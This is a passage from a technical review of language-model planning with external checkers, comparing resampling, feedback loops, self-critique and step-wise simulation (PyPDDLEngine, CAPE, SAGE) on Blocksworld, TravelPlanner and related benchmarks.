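With p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, the share of accepted plans that are wrong is 0.045/0.145, or about 31%. The share is this high even though the checker catches 95% of bad plans, because the model writes nine bad plans for every good one. More attempts don't change this share, but they increase the number of wrong plans that reach the user.

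| Outcome, with p = 0.1 and f = 0.05 | 1 attempt | Up to 10 attempts | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid plan returned | 10% | 55% | 69% |
| Invalid plan returned | 4.5% | 25% | 31% |
| Nothing returned | 85.5% | 21% | 0% |

Iyengar gives a general formula for the first row. If a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted, the chance of returning a correct answer within N attempts is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), which can never exceed a/s.

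Wrong acceptances are most common on hard tasks. With the same checker, only about 1% of acceptances would be wrong if each attempt's chance of being correct were p = 0.8, but 71% would be wrong at p = 0.02. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in programming. They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then tested them more thoroughly. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the thorough tests more often, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the researchers also penalized each faulty program, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. For some weak models it was zero, so it was better not to use them.

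Rejecting a valid plan is less of a problem than accepting an invalid one, since the model can usually produce another valid plan. In planning, the main risk is a domain file that omits a condition, like the faulty Blocksworld file that let the arm lift a block from underneath others. Each retry gives the model another chance to write an invalid plan that passes because the condition is missing.

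### A model checking its own plans

A language model can also criticise its own plan. This needs no formal description of the task, but it makes the checker unsound. Stechly and colleagues compared self-critique with external checking on Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld (the same problem with its terms renamed), graph colouring and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. GPT-4 attempted 100 tasks in each domain. The loops with self-critique or feedback ran for up to 15 rounds and kept all earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt.

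| Percentage solved | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Graph colouring | Game of 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 40 | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| Self-critique | 55 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| External checker, reject only | 60 | 10 | 38 | 36 |
| External checker, first error | 87 | 8 | 37 | 38 |
| External checker, all errors | 83 | 6 | 34 | – |
| Resampling, 15 attempts | 68 | 9 | 40 | 28 |
| Resampling, 25 attempts | 72 | 14 | 44 | 42 |

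Self-critique made three of the four results worse. When tested separately as a checker, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings, so the loop often discarded a right answer and ended on a wrong one. In Blocksworld, it accepted 19% of the invalid plans and rejected 15% of the valid ones. At those rates, if 40% of the plans it checked were valid, about a quarter of the plans it accepted would be invalid.

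Later work found that the instructions for the critique matter a lot. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) told the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check them and write out the resulting state, which is VAL's procedure carried out in text. On the 600 small Blocksworld tasks from PlanBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when a majority of five critiques decided each verdict. With VAL providing the feedback instead, it reached 91.5%.

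In a test with three to seven blocks, removing the instructions about verifying each action cut the final success rate from 79.5% to 57.5%, barely above the 56% of the first attempts. The earlier negative result therefore came at least partly from how Stechly and colleagues asked for the critique, although the models and planning prompts also differed.

The gap between self-critique and VAL widened on a larger set of tasks with three to seven blocks, where the model reached 79.5% with its own critiques and 92.7% with the validator. Most of the self-critique errors were invalid plans that the model had accepted, and nothing distinguishes them from the valid ones. If a task already exists in PDDL, a validator gives a better verdict and uses no tokens. On Mystery Blocksworld, both self-critique and VAL stopped at about 37%, because even a perfect checker cannot help when the model never writes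 a valid plan.

Adding more language-model judges does not necessarily solve the problem. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. A majority vote lowers the best attainable precision whenever it increases the ratio of false acceptances to true ones.

### Travel plans, schedules and o1

Kambhampati and colleagues first reported results for LLM-Modulo on classical planning tasks. With VAL's feedback, the success rate rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics within 15 rounds, but only to about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. Their group then turned to travel and scheduling, where users state their wishes in ordinary language and code can check most of the requirements.

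In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) used 180 requests from TravelPlanner, a benchmark that supplies data on flights, hotels and restaurants and asks for an itinerary. They turned the benchmark's scoring rules into critics and allowed ten rounds. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0% to 5%. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced nine correct itineraries with all the critics, five with only the common-sense critics, three with only the hard-constraint critics and two with only the format critic. The numbers are small, but they illustrate that a plan can pass every critic in use and still be wrong. The researchers also asked GPT-4 Turbo to write critics from a description of their purpose, and its code usually needed only minor corrections.

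*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) again compared one unchecked attempt with up to ten rounds of LLM-Modulo. The study was larger and added Natural Plan, a benchmark for planning trips between cities, meetings with friends and calendar appointments.

| Success rate, one attempt → LLM-Modulo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
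| TravelPlanner | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trip planning | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting planning | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

Every result improved, but the comparison does not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of nine extra attempts. Some of the gain may also come from fixing format errors, which the first critic catches. In the meeting task, the goal is to schedule as many meetings as possible, but the critic checks only that each planned meeting can take place, so a plan with too few meetings could still pass.

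The largest gains came with o1-preview. Valmeekam and colleagues ran it on their five hardest sets of tasks and stopped when further rounds added little or the cost became too high. The table also gives the upper limit for independent attempts, calculated by putting the average p into the formula and counting each round as one attempt.

| Task set | One attempt | With the loop | Rounds | Upper limit for independent attempts |
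| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more actions (110 tasks) | 24% | 98% | 7 | 85% |
| Sokoban (55) | 13% | 44% | 7 | 61% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points (50) | 64% | 94% | 10 | almost 100% |
| TravelPlanner (180) | 10% | 65% | 10 | 65% |
| Trip planning, 10 cities (200) | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | 15% |

The Blocksworld result is well above what independent attempts could achieve, which is good evidence that the feedback helped. In TravelPlanner, the loop reached the highest success rate that independent attempts could achieve if all tasks were equally hard. Differences in difficulty would lower that limit, so feedback probably helped there too. The Sokoban and graph-colouring results could be explained by resampling alone.

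The loop raised the total cost in every set, but the cost per solved task changed much less, falling from $2.00 to $1.29 in Blocksworld and rising from about $6 to $8.50 in Sokoban. The weaker o1-mini gained less from the loop on long Blocksworld tasks, where its success rate rose from 1% to 10%. A cheap model could be enough on easier tasks. GPT-4o mini solved 97% of the calendar tasks within 50 rounds for $2.48, while o1-mini solved 94% for $2.70 with one attempt per task.

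All these models are now obsolete. No published study seems to have compared feedback prompting with resampling on planning tasks using a 2026 frontier model.

### How much to tell the model

In the three-block task, C starts on A, and the goal is A on B and B on C. Suppose that the model proposes to pick up A, stack it on B, pick up B and stack it on C. The checker could return any of these messages:

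| Level of feedback | Message |
| --- | --- |
| Reject only | The plan is invalid. |
| First error | Step 1: A is not clear. |
| All errors, skipping illegal actions | Step 1: A is not clear. Step 2: the arm does not hold A. Goal: A is not on B. |
| All errors, applying illegal actions anyway | Step 1: A is not clear. Step 3: B is not clear. |

The full list of errors in a plan depends on what state the checker assumes after an illegal action, since such an action has no defined result. If the checker skips the illegal action in step 1, it also reports an error in step 2 that is only a consequence of the first. If it applies the action's effects anyway, it finds a separate mistake: the plan puts A on B before B has moved.

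A model that sees only the first error might add two actions at the start, to unstack C and put it down. The checker would then reject the new plan at step 5 because A is on B. A third attempt could reverse the order and succeed. The error messages don't show whether the legal actions were leading towards the goal. Kambhampati and colleagues also allow constructive critics, which do some of the planning themselves by suggesting part of a plan.

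Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback matters little, and that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. Their results support this in three domains but not in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 87% of tasks when told the first error and 68% with the same number of attempts without feedback. With 100 tasks, that difference is too large to attribute to chance. Listing all the errors was no better than giving the first. In the calendar tasks of Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4o mini also did about as well when told the first error as when told all of them, and did worse when told only that its answer was wrong.

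Detailed feedback can help more when its author knows the solution. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, and the worked solution where available, and explained a solver model's mistakes without revealing the answer. The solver had up to ten rounds on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. With this feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached a final score of 73.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, 26.7 percentage points higher than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. A plan validator has no worked solution, so its messages cannot be as helpful.

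Even with this help, every model levelled off below the score it would have reached by using all the correct feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. On four of the benchmarks, two versions of Claude 3.7 had received sound feedback but failed to apply it in 63% to 100% of the questions they still got wrong, depending on the benchmark and the version. Neither the model's confidence nor its familiarity with the subject explained the failures.

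Two studies found smaller benefits from feedback. In *GraphInstruct* (2026), GPT-4o mini built graphs to a specification in three rounds. Its average quality score was 0.749 when it retried without any check, 0.795 with only a pass or fail verdict, and 0.810 with the exact constraint, expected value and observed value. The pass or fail verdict alone gave about three quarters of the gain. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), a task in numerical mathematics, the checker accepted refinements of failed proposals at nearly the same rate as fresh proposals, 20 of 42 (48%) compared with 25 of 55 (45%).

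The most careful comparison uses formal proofs, which, like PDDL plans, have a sound checker. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) took failed proofs in the proof language Lean and varied only the contents of the next prompt. Each model had four attempts at each problem with each prompt.

| Contents of the next prompt | Qwen3.6-27B, solved of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved of 137 |
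| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for a correct proof, with no mention of failure | 45 | 34 |
| Also a notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Notice and error message, without the proof | 41 | 30 |

Showing a model its own failed proof lowered the success rate most, apparently because the model copied it. DeepSeek-Prover reproduced the failed proof in 61% of its attempts. When the prompt contained a failed proof of another theorem instead, copying almost disappeared and the success rate recovered. Including the error message reversed most of the decline for Qwen, mainly where the failed proof used obsolete syntax and the message identified it. It did not help DeepSeek-Prover.

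No form of feedback gave a clear advantage over a fresh attempt. Li and Li also ran longer loops of up to 64 attempts on 11 problems per model. Qwen solved 45% when given its accumulated proofs and error messages and 63% with fresh attempts, a difference that could be due to chance with so few problems. DeepSeek-Prover solved 25% with feedback and 75% with fresh attempts. Feedback did no better than fresh attempts when both methods were given the same number of tokens.

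These results may not carry over to planning, because the tests used proofs and fairly small models, and Qwen ran without its reasoning mode. The Blocksworld results show that feedback can beat resampling in some planning domains, but resampling is still the right baseline for any feedback loop because it is simpler and its prompts do not grow. A builder who uses feedback should give the model the first error and test a prompt that leaves out the failed plan.

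### Signs that a loop is stuck

A program can detect most stuck loops from its own log, without understanding the task:

- The model returns a plan that the checker has already rejected.
- The complaint is the same as before, at the same step, even though the wording or later actions have changed.
- The model alternates between two mistakes. In the three-block task, it might put B on C at once and find A buried, then clear A and stack it on B, and find that it cannot lift B, and then return to the first plan.
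- Across many tasks, the share solved has stopped rising from one round to the next.

When a model repeats an earlier plan, its answers need more variety. Jiang and colleagues found that gradually raising the temperature did little by itself. Generating 25 answers at a time and discarding those the model had already tried worked better, but the models still fell short of their target scores. Asking for several plans at once can have a similar effect. In calendar scheduling, it raised GPT-4o mini's success rate after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%, although it also gave the checker many more candidates to test.

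If the checker keeps reporting the same error, it may help to remove the offending option from the prompt instead of asking the model to avoid it. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues removed hotels that broke a rule in TravelPlanner. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 21% to 36%, but GPT-4o mini's hardly changed. Another simple remedy is to clear the context and start again, and Li and Li's results suggest doing this early in the loop.

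Switching to another model may help less than expected. Jiang and colleagues found that different models failed to correct their answers after feedback on different questions, but Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on the same mathematics problems. A task that several models fail may be hard or may have no solution. Since a validator cannot distinguish these cases, the next step for a task in PDDL is to run a complete planner.

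## Checking each action as it is proposed

In step-wise checking, a simulator tests each action before the model generates the next one, so it catches a mistake at step 1 immediately, whereas a validator that checks only finished plans catches it after the model has written every later step.

Checking each action as it is proposed keeps illegal actions out of the plan, but the model has to process far more text. In the main comparison with resampling, a small model solved 68 of 102 Blocksworld tasks with step-wise checking and 65 without it, but checking used almost six times as many tokens per solved task. In a later test, two stronger models solved fewer Blocksworld tasks when choosing one action at a time than when answering a single prompt.

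### The PyPDDLEngine simulator

A language model operates PyPDDLEngine, the step simulator that Göbel and colleagues built, through tool calls, structured requests that the calling program passes on to the engine. These follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, so the engine works with models from different companies. It offers seven operations:

| Operation | What it does or returns |
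| --- | --- |
| Initialise | Loads the domain and the task and sets the initial state |
| Query state | Returns all facts that are currently true |
| Query legal actions | Returns every action whose precondition holds in the current state |
| Execute action | Applies one action; returns a success flag, the new state and whether the goal holds |
| Reset | Restores the initial state |
| Query history | Returns the actions taken so far |
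| Validate plan | Checks whether a complete sequence of actions reaches the goal |

The model selects which operation to use and when. It can request the legal actions before every move, or work them out from the PDDL in its prompt and execute one directly. The run ends when the engine confirms a complete plan, time runs out, or the model gives up.

The public release differs slightly. Its directory page, Glama's *pypddlengine*, lists ten tools, including a separate goal check and tools for rereading the PDDL, but no plan validation. Resetting also clears the action history in that version. It does not clear the model's own context, so the failed attempt is still there when the model starts again, whereas a resampled attempt begins without it.

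### The three-block task, one action at a time

In the three-block task, where the goal is A on B on C, a run in which the model makes two mistakes could go as follows:

| Call | Request | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Initialise | C on A; A and B on the table |
| 2 | Query legal actions | Unstack C from A; pick up B |
| 3 | Execute "pick up A" | Failure; state unchanged |
| 4 | Execute "pick up B" | Success; arm holds B; goal not reached |
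| 5 | Execute "stack B on C" | Success; B on C on A; goal not reached |
| 6 | Reset | C on A; A and B on the table |
| 7–12 | Execute the six correct actions in turn | Success each time; goal reached after the last |
| 13 | Validate the six-action plan | Valid |

The engine catches the first mistake immediately, at call 3. The actions in the second mistake, at calls 4 and 5, are legal, so the model has to notice that mistake without help. If it asked for the legal actions after call 5, the only one would be to take B off C again.

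It could also continue without a reset and finish with a valid plan of ten actions. Resetting keeps the detour out of the final plan, which is an advantage of working in a simulation. A robot that has already moved the blocks has to move them back.

### The comparison on 102 tasks

Göbel and colleagues tested four methods on 102 Blocksworld tasks from the International Planning Competition, with a limit of 180 seconds per task. Two were the Fast Downward configurations, and the other two used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Of the Claude methods, "direct" used resampling and "agentic" used step-wise checking with PyPDDLEngine.

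| | Fast Downward, either configuration | Resampling | Step-wise checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved | 87 (85.3%) | 65 (63.7%) | 68 (66.7%) |
| Ran out of time | 15 | 37 | 28 |
| Gave up early | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Mean tokens per task | – | 28,488 | 169,864 |
| Tokens per solved task | – | 44,705 | 254,796 |

The ratio of tokens per solved task, 5.7 to 1, understates how many extra tokens each additional solution took, because it spreads them over all 68 solved tasks. Over the whole test, step-wise checking used about 14.4 million more tokens than resampling and solved three more tasks, which is 4.8 million tokens for each additional solution.

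On six tasks, the model stopped after classifying the task as unsolvable. All six were solvable, because in Blocksworld any physically possible arrangement can be turned into any other, and resampling solved four of them. A builder can guard against this by treating "unsolvable" as a failed attempt. Switching to resampling on these tasks would have raised the total from 68 to 72, if it had found the same four plans in the time left.

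Step-wise checking did slightly better than resampling on tasks of medium difficulty but worse on tasks 81 to 90, where it solved two of ten and resampling solved five. Two of the six early exits were in this group and account for most of the gap. Of the 15 tasks on which both Fast Downward configurations ran out of time, step-wise checking solved four and resampling solved two, including one task that both solved. One of the four step-wise solutions was a 186-action plan that neither resampling nor Fast Downward found.

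On the 49 tasks that all four methods solved, plans averaged 51 actions with resampling, 55 with step-wise checking, 58 with the Fast Downward configuration that keeps shortening its plan, and 97 with the Fast Downward configuration that stops at its first plan. Seeing every state did not help the model find shorter plans. On the ten easiest tasks, step-wise checking averaged 15.8 actions, probably because the model left some detours in, while the other three methods each averaged 14.0.

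Göbel and colleagues suggest that the model's plans are short because it reproduces good solutions memorized from its training data. They note that their experiment cannot confirm this, and other explanations are possible. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports near-optimal plans from Gemini 3.0 Pro both in Blocksworld and in less familiar graph-rewriting problems. The number of reasoning tokens grew in proportion to the plan's complexity, as expected if the model were working through the steps in order.

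Short plans are weak evidence of memorisation, because a simple routine that puts every out-of-place block on the table and then builds the towers would also produce them. Any plan must move each of those blocks at least once, and this routine moves each at most twice, so its plans are at most twice the minimum length.

### Whether the three extra solutions mean anything

Göbel and colleagues ran each method once per task because repeated runs would have cost too much. They call the advantage of step-wise checking "consistent but modest". "Consistent" is hard to justify because the three-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, if we treat the two sets of results as independent samples.

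The methods worked on the same tasks, so a paired comparison is more precise. The published counts are enough to reconstruct it:

| | Resampling solved it | Resampling failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step-wise checking solved it | 50 | 18 |
| Step-wise checking failed | 15 | 19 |

Only the 33 tasks on which the methods disagreed carry information about which is better. With b = 18, c = 15 and n = 102,

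difference = (b − c)/n = 2.9 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 5.6 points

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +14 points. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 15 would occur nearly three-quarters of the time. At this rate of disagreement, roughly 2,900 tasks would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points.

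The figure of 4.8 million tokens per extra solution is equally uncertain. At the top of the interval, step-wise checking would solve about 14 more tasks, at about one million tokens each. At the bottom, it would use more tokens and solve fewer tasks. The evidence that step-wise checking uses more tokens is much stronger than the evidence that it solves more tasks, because average use differed sixfold.

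Together, the two methods solved 83 tasks, far more than either alone. Each method ran only once per task, so this result doesn't establish that they are good at different tasks or that a system should run both. Two runs of the same method might disagree just as often.

The number of attempts also gives an upper bound on the success rate of one-shot prompting. Resampling needed a median of two attempts on the 65 tasks it solved and 15 on those it failed. The median of 65 values is the 33rd, so at most 32 tasks can have needed only one attempt, and a single unchecked prompt would have solved no more than 31% of the 102 tasks. Both methods at least doubled that rate, and resampling used far fewer tokens. For this model, nearly all of the benefit came from having a checker and more than one try. Checking whole plans rather than single actions made little measurable difference.

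These results cover one small model in one domain. The two methods had the same amount of time but not the same number of tokens, and the researchers could choose the temperature for resampling but not for the step-wise set-up. A stronger model might make better use of the simulator, or need it less.

### Whether the feedback is "self-assessed"

Göbel and colleagues explain the small gain by comparing their system with coding agents, which improve greatly when they can run the programs they write. A compiler error or a failed test comes from outside the model. Feedback on single PDDL steps, they argue, is "self-assessed" because the model has to judge its own progress.

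The term only partly fits. The engine determines whether an action is legal, what state it leads to and whether the goal holds, and the model cannot override it. The goal flag is set only when the whole goal is met, so the model has to assess its own progress until then, as it did after stacking B on C in the three-block run.

The most obvious progress signal, the number of goal facts that hold, can be misleading. Stacking B on C would raise that number from zero to one, but it would also lengthen the shortest way to finish from six actions to eight. Göbel and colleagues propose returning a heuristic estimate of the distance to the goal after each step, which would directly test their explanation that the failures came from a missing progress signal. Their experiment did not vary the feedback, so it cannot establish that cause.

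At least two other explanations fit the results. One is that an external checker already judged every plan in the resampling method. The methods differed in how often they consulted a checker, so the difference in results could be small even if external feedback is very valuable.

The time limit may also have limited the step-wise method's results. The 186-action plan took between 108 and 136 seconds, or about 0.6 to 0.7 seconds per action. At that pace, the model could submit 250 to 310 actions within the 180-second limit if it made no mistakes. On tasks 81 to 90, even the shorter of Fast Downward's plans averaged 328 actions. The model's plans tend to be shorter than that, but submitting every action may still have taken too long on some of these tasks. Resampling, by contrast, took only about 12 seconds per failed attempt. A longer limit could therefore change the result on the hardest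 tasks.

### CAPE and the value of explaining a failed precondition

Checking actions one by one predates PyPDDLEngine. In *CAPE*, Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022) used failed preconditions to correct a robot's plan, and *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning* (2023) includes a prompt for a single PDDL action at a time.

In CAPE, a language model describes the next step in ordinary words, and a second, smaller model matches the description to the most similar action the robot can perform. A program then checks the action's preconditions. If one fails, the next prompt contains the task, the steps so far and a message about the failure, and the model proposes a corrective action. For example, a robot told to prepare for a run tried to walk while sitting. In response to the failure message, the model had it stand up first.

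Raman and colleagues varied how much detail the error message gave. It could state only that the action had failed, name the action and object, or give the violated precondition. In some versions, the prompt also included three examples of errors and their corrections. They tested 100 household tasks in seven scenes of VirtualHome, a simulated home. A plan counted as executable if every action was legal. For half of the tasks, five people judged whether the part of the plan before the first illegal action achieved the plan's purpose.

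| Method | Executable | Judged correct | Corrections per plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 72.5% | 38.2% | – |
| Trying the model's next-best actions | 76.4% | 38.9% | 7.7 |
| SayCan with perfect legality checks | 100% | 28.9% | – |
| CAPE, told only of the failure | 97.6% | 41.1% | 1.1 |
| CAPE, told the violated precondition | 98.3% | 42.6% | 0.7 |
| CAPE, also given three examples | 98.6% | 47.0% | 0.9 |
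| CAPE, also with a new rule for matching actions | 96.3% | 49.6% | 1.8 |

The paper's abstract emphasises the rise from 28.9% to 49.6%, but that is a comparison with SayCan, which did worse than having no feedback at all. SayCan is an earlier system that scores possible actions by how likely the model is to suggest them and whether the robot can perform them now. Legality checks made all its plans executable but did not make them good because, as Raman and colleagues explain, the checks can steer the robot towards actions that are possible but do nothing to remove the obstacle.

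CAPE's best version gained 11.5 points over no feedback. Telling the model only that an action had failed contributed about 3 of these points, naming the violated precondition 1.5, giving examples 4.5 and the new matching rule 2.6. For executability, the bare failure notice alone was nearly enough. Naming the precondition made more difference on a real robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot with one arm. The share of plans judged correct there rose from 18% with the bare notice to 32% with the precondition and 45% with the examples, but the test had only six tasks in two scenes, and the judges often disagreed.

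CAPE's clearest advantage over blind retries is that it resolved more of the errors it met. When the program tried the next-best action, it resolved 202 precondition errors and left 5,168 unresolved. When the model was given the violated precondition and the examples, CAPE resolved 396 and left 225 unresolved. Another guess at the same step seldom helps if the robot must first take an extra action to get something it lacks.

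These results come from models of the GPT-3 generation. A current model makes fewer elementary errors, so a precondition check has less to correct.

### A gate in front of the robot

A precondition check can also protect a robot from a bad plan without taking part in the planning. The checker in *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) is a Python program of about 250 lines that tracks what a household robot has found, what it is holding and which containers are open. It blocks an action that breaks a rule, such as picking up an object the robot has not located. It uses no tokens and takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan.

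The researchers tested this gate in a simulated home with open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. On 38 tasks, it blocked 206 illegal actions from four of the models. When a model wrote the whole plan in one call, adding the gate and repairing the blocked actions raised the share of steps that the simulator accepted by 10.7 percentage points. For three methods with more elaborate prompting, the gains ranged from 1.6 to 8.1 points and could have been due to chance.

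On a separate benchmark of 305 tasks with its own scoring program, the check raised the share of executable plans by about 3.6 points for the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but lowered it slightly for the model with 14 billion. It did not change how often plans achieved their goals. This agrees with CAPE's results for SayCan. Removing illegal actions makes a plan executable, but the plan may still not achieve what the user wanted.

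The complete SAGE system used about seven times as many tokens as a single prompt. The tokens go to splitting the task into sub-goals, writing steps for each and rewriting those that fail, while the check itself uses none. Bui and colleagues made repairs with fewer model calls by regenerating only the rest of the current sub-goal. Every method they tested recovered from every deliberately caused failure, but theirs took an average of 1.2 model calls, compared with 2.9 to 3.7 for methods that rewrote the whole remaining plan.

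Someone has to write down the preconditions for this kind of gate, although Bui and colleagues also recovered 14 of their 16 rules automatically from records of which actions had succeeded. In many software environments no rules exist, and the model has to judge whether it is ready to act. In *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the model checked whether its current sub-goal was feasible and, if something was missing, inserted a new sub-goal to obtain it.

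The method raised the success rate by up to 22 percentage points over ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result. The test used AppWorld, a benchmark of interactive coding tasks. The check still relies on the model's own judgement, so it does not guarantee that an action is legal.

### Tests with stronger models

No one seems to have repeated the PyPDDLEngine experiment with a frontier model. The closest published test is by Obadinma and Zhu, who needed baseline scores for their study of misleading names. On tasks with ordinary names, using 250 instances of each, they compared one-shot prompting, feedback prompting with up to three attempts, and ReAct, in which the model chose each action after seeing the result of the previous one.

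| Model and task | One-shot prompting | Feedback prompting | One action at a time (ReAct) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, Blocksworld | 89% | 92% | 64% |
| o4-mini, Blocksworld | 92% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1, unlock a door | 83% | 85% | 99% |
| o4-mini, unlock a door | 93% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1, go to an object | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini, go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% |

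Even without a validator or a second attempt, one-shot prompting beat ReAct in Blocksworld by 25 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 8 points for o4-mini. With 250 instances, either gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In the door task, where an agent has to fetch a key and walk to a locked door on a grid, choosing one action at a time worked better than one-shot prompting for both models.

The results may differ because the tasks are difficult in different ways. On a grid, a model can easily lose track of its position and direction, and each observation corrects this. In Blocksworld, the hard part is ordering the moves. A reasoning model can work out the full order before it answers, but when it has to give one action at a time, it must either retain that order or work it out again. ReAct also limits the number of steps, which could have cut off some runs. Obadinma and Zhu did not investigate the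 difference, so these explanations are guesses.

Feedback prompting did at least as well as one-shot prompting in all six rows and was the best method in Blocksworld for both models. It is the more promising option in Blocksworld for anyone who already has a validator, and it needs at most three model calls.

A method called "ReAct" may not show the model the result of every action. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) has a baseline called ReAct with oracle feedback, in which the model gets one error report on a complete plan and one chance to correct it. Any report of a ReAct success rate therefore needs to state what feedback the model received and how often.

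### Planning several actions ahead

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) examined the same choice outside classical planning. A model answered questions by calling a series of tools. For example, it might look up two companies in a database and compare their numbers of employees. In one condition, the model chose each call after seeing the previous result. In the other, it wrote out all the calls in advance and revised the plan only if a call failed.

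Otani and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on about 3,000 questions and ran every test three times. Planning ahead was about as accurate as choosing each step in turn, even on questions that needed long chains of calls, and it used between a third and a half as many tokens. The repeated runs and the number of models make this stronger evidence on token use than the Blocksworld experiment. The result applies to questions whose steps the model can foresee. They expect step-by-step choice to remain useful when the model has to explore before it knows what to do.

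A system can also check at intervals. In *As Expected?* (2026), the model issues a batch of actions along with the result it expects from them. A separate check compares the expected result with the observed one and either lets the batch continue or calls for a new plan, so the model doesn't have to reread its context before every action. The same idea would work with a PDDL simulator. The model could submit ten actions at once, and the simulator could stop at the first illegal one and return the state reached so far. This would identify the illegal action as precisely as checking each step does, but only after the model had written the whole batch.

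## Why legal actions do not ensure that the goal is reached

Checking each step can keep every illegal action out of a plan without bringing the plan closer to its goal. In a 2025 experiment, four language models that could choose only among legal moves solved none of 50 small sliding puzzles. A model given the legal actions must still avoid those that make the goal unreachable and find those that lead towards it, and most checkers help with neither task.

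### Legality, reachability and distance

Let h*(s) be the number of actions in a shortest plan from state s to the goal, with h*(s) = ∞ if no plan exists. A check on action a in state s could answer three different questions:

- Is the action legal? It is if γ(s, a) has a value.
- Is the goal still reachable afterwards? It is if h*(γ(s, a)) is finite.
- Is the goal nearer? It is if h*(γ(s, a)) is smaller than h*(s).

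A legal action can lead away from the goal, as in the three-block task, where C starts on A and the goal is A on B on C. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, a legal action can even make the goal unreachable. *PACE* (2026) explains that a box pushed into a corner can never leave it, whereas any move in a sliding puzzle is reversible.

| Action | Legal? | Goal still reachable? | Shortest remaining plan |
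| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks: pick up A, which is under C | No | – | – |
| Blocks: unstack C from A | Yes | Yes | Falls from 6 to 5 |
| Blocks: pick up B | Yes | Yes | Rises from 6 to 7 |
| Blocks: then stack B on C, burying A | Yes | Yes | Rises from 7 to 8 |
| Sokoban: push the only box into a corner that is not its target | Yes | No | No plan remains |

In Blocksworld, the next action can always undo the last one, so a bad action wastes at most two actions. But in Sokoban, one legal push can lead to a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable.

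A typical step simulator reports whether an action is legal and whether the goal now holds. Checking legality is easy because the program only compares a few preconditions with the current state. Deciding whether a fact is still reachable is PSPACE-hard in general (*ACPBench*, 2024), so no known fast method works for every task. Computing h*, the exact distance to the goal, is at least as hard. A program that had h* for every state would not need a language model, because it could keep choosing an action that lowers h* until it reached the goal.

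Planners therefore use approximations. One of the most common is the delete relaxation, which treats actions as adding facts but never deleting any. A goal that is unreachable under this assumption is also unreachable in the real task, but a goal that is reachable under it may still be unreachable in the real task. The relaxation detects that the box in the corner is stuck, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. It does not detect that a tower with A on B and B on A is impossible. If nothing is ever deleted, both blocks stay clear and the arm stays empty, so the two facts can come true one after the other.

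### Choosing among legal moves

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) separated the task of reaching the goal from that of identifying legal moves. It used the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three grid with one gap. The puzzle has no dead ends, and every solvable arrangement can be solved in 31 moves or fewer. At each turn, the model received the current board, its own previous move and a list of all legal moves, from which it chose one. It could make up to 50 moves.

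None of the four models solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% and Llama 3.1 8B in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually avoided this, but it made nearly 47 legal moves on average and brought the tiles only about six squares closer to their places in total.

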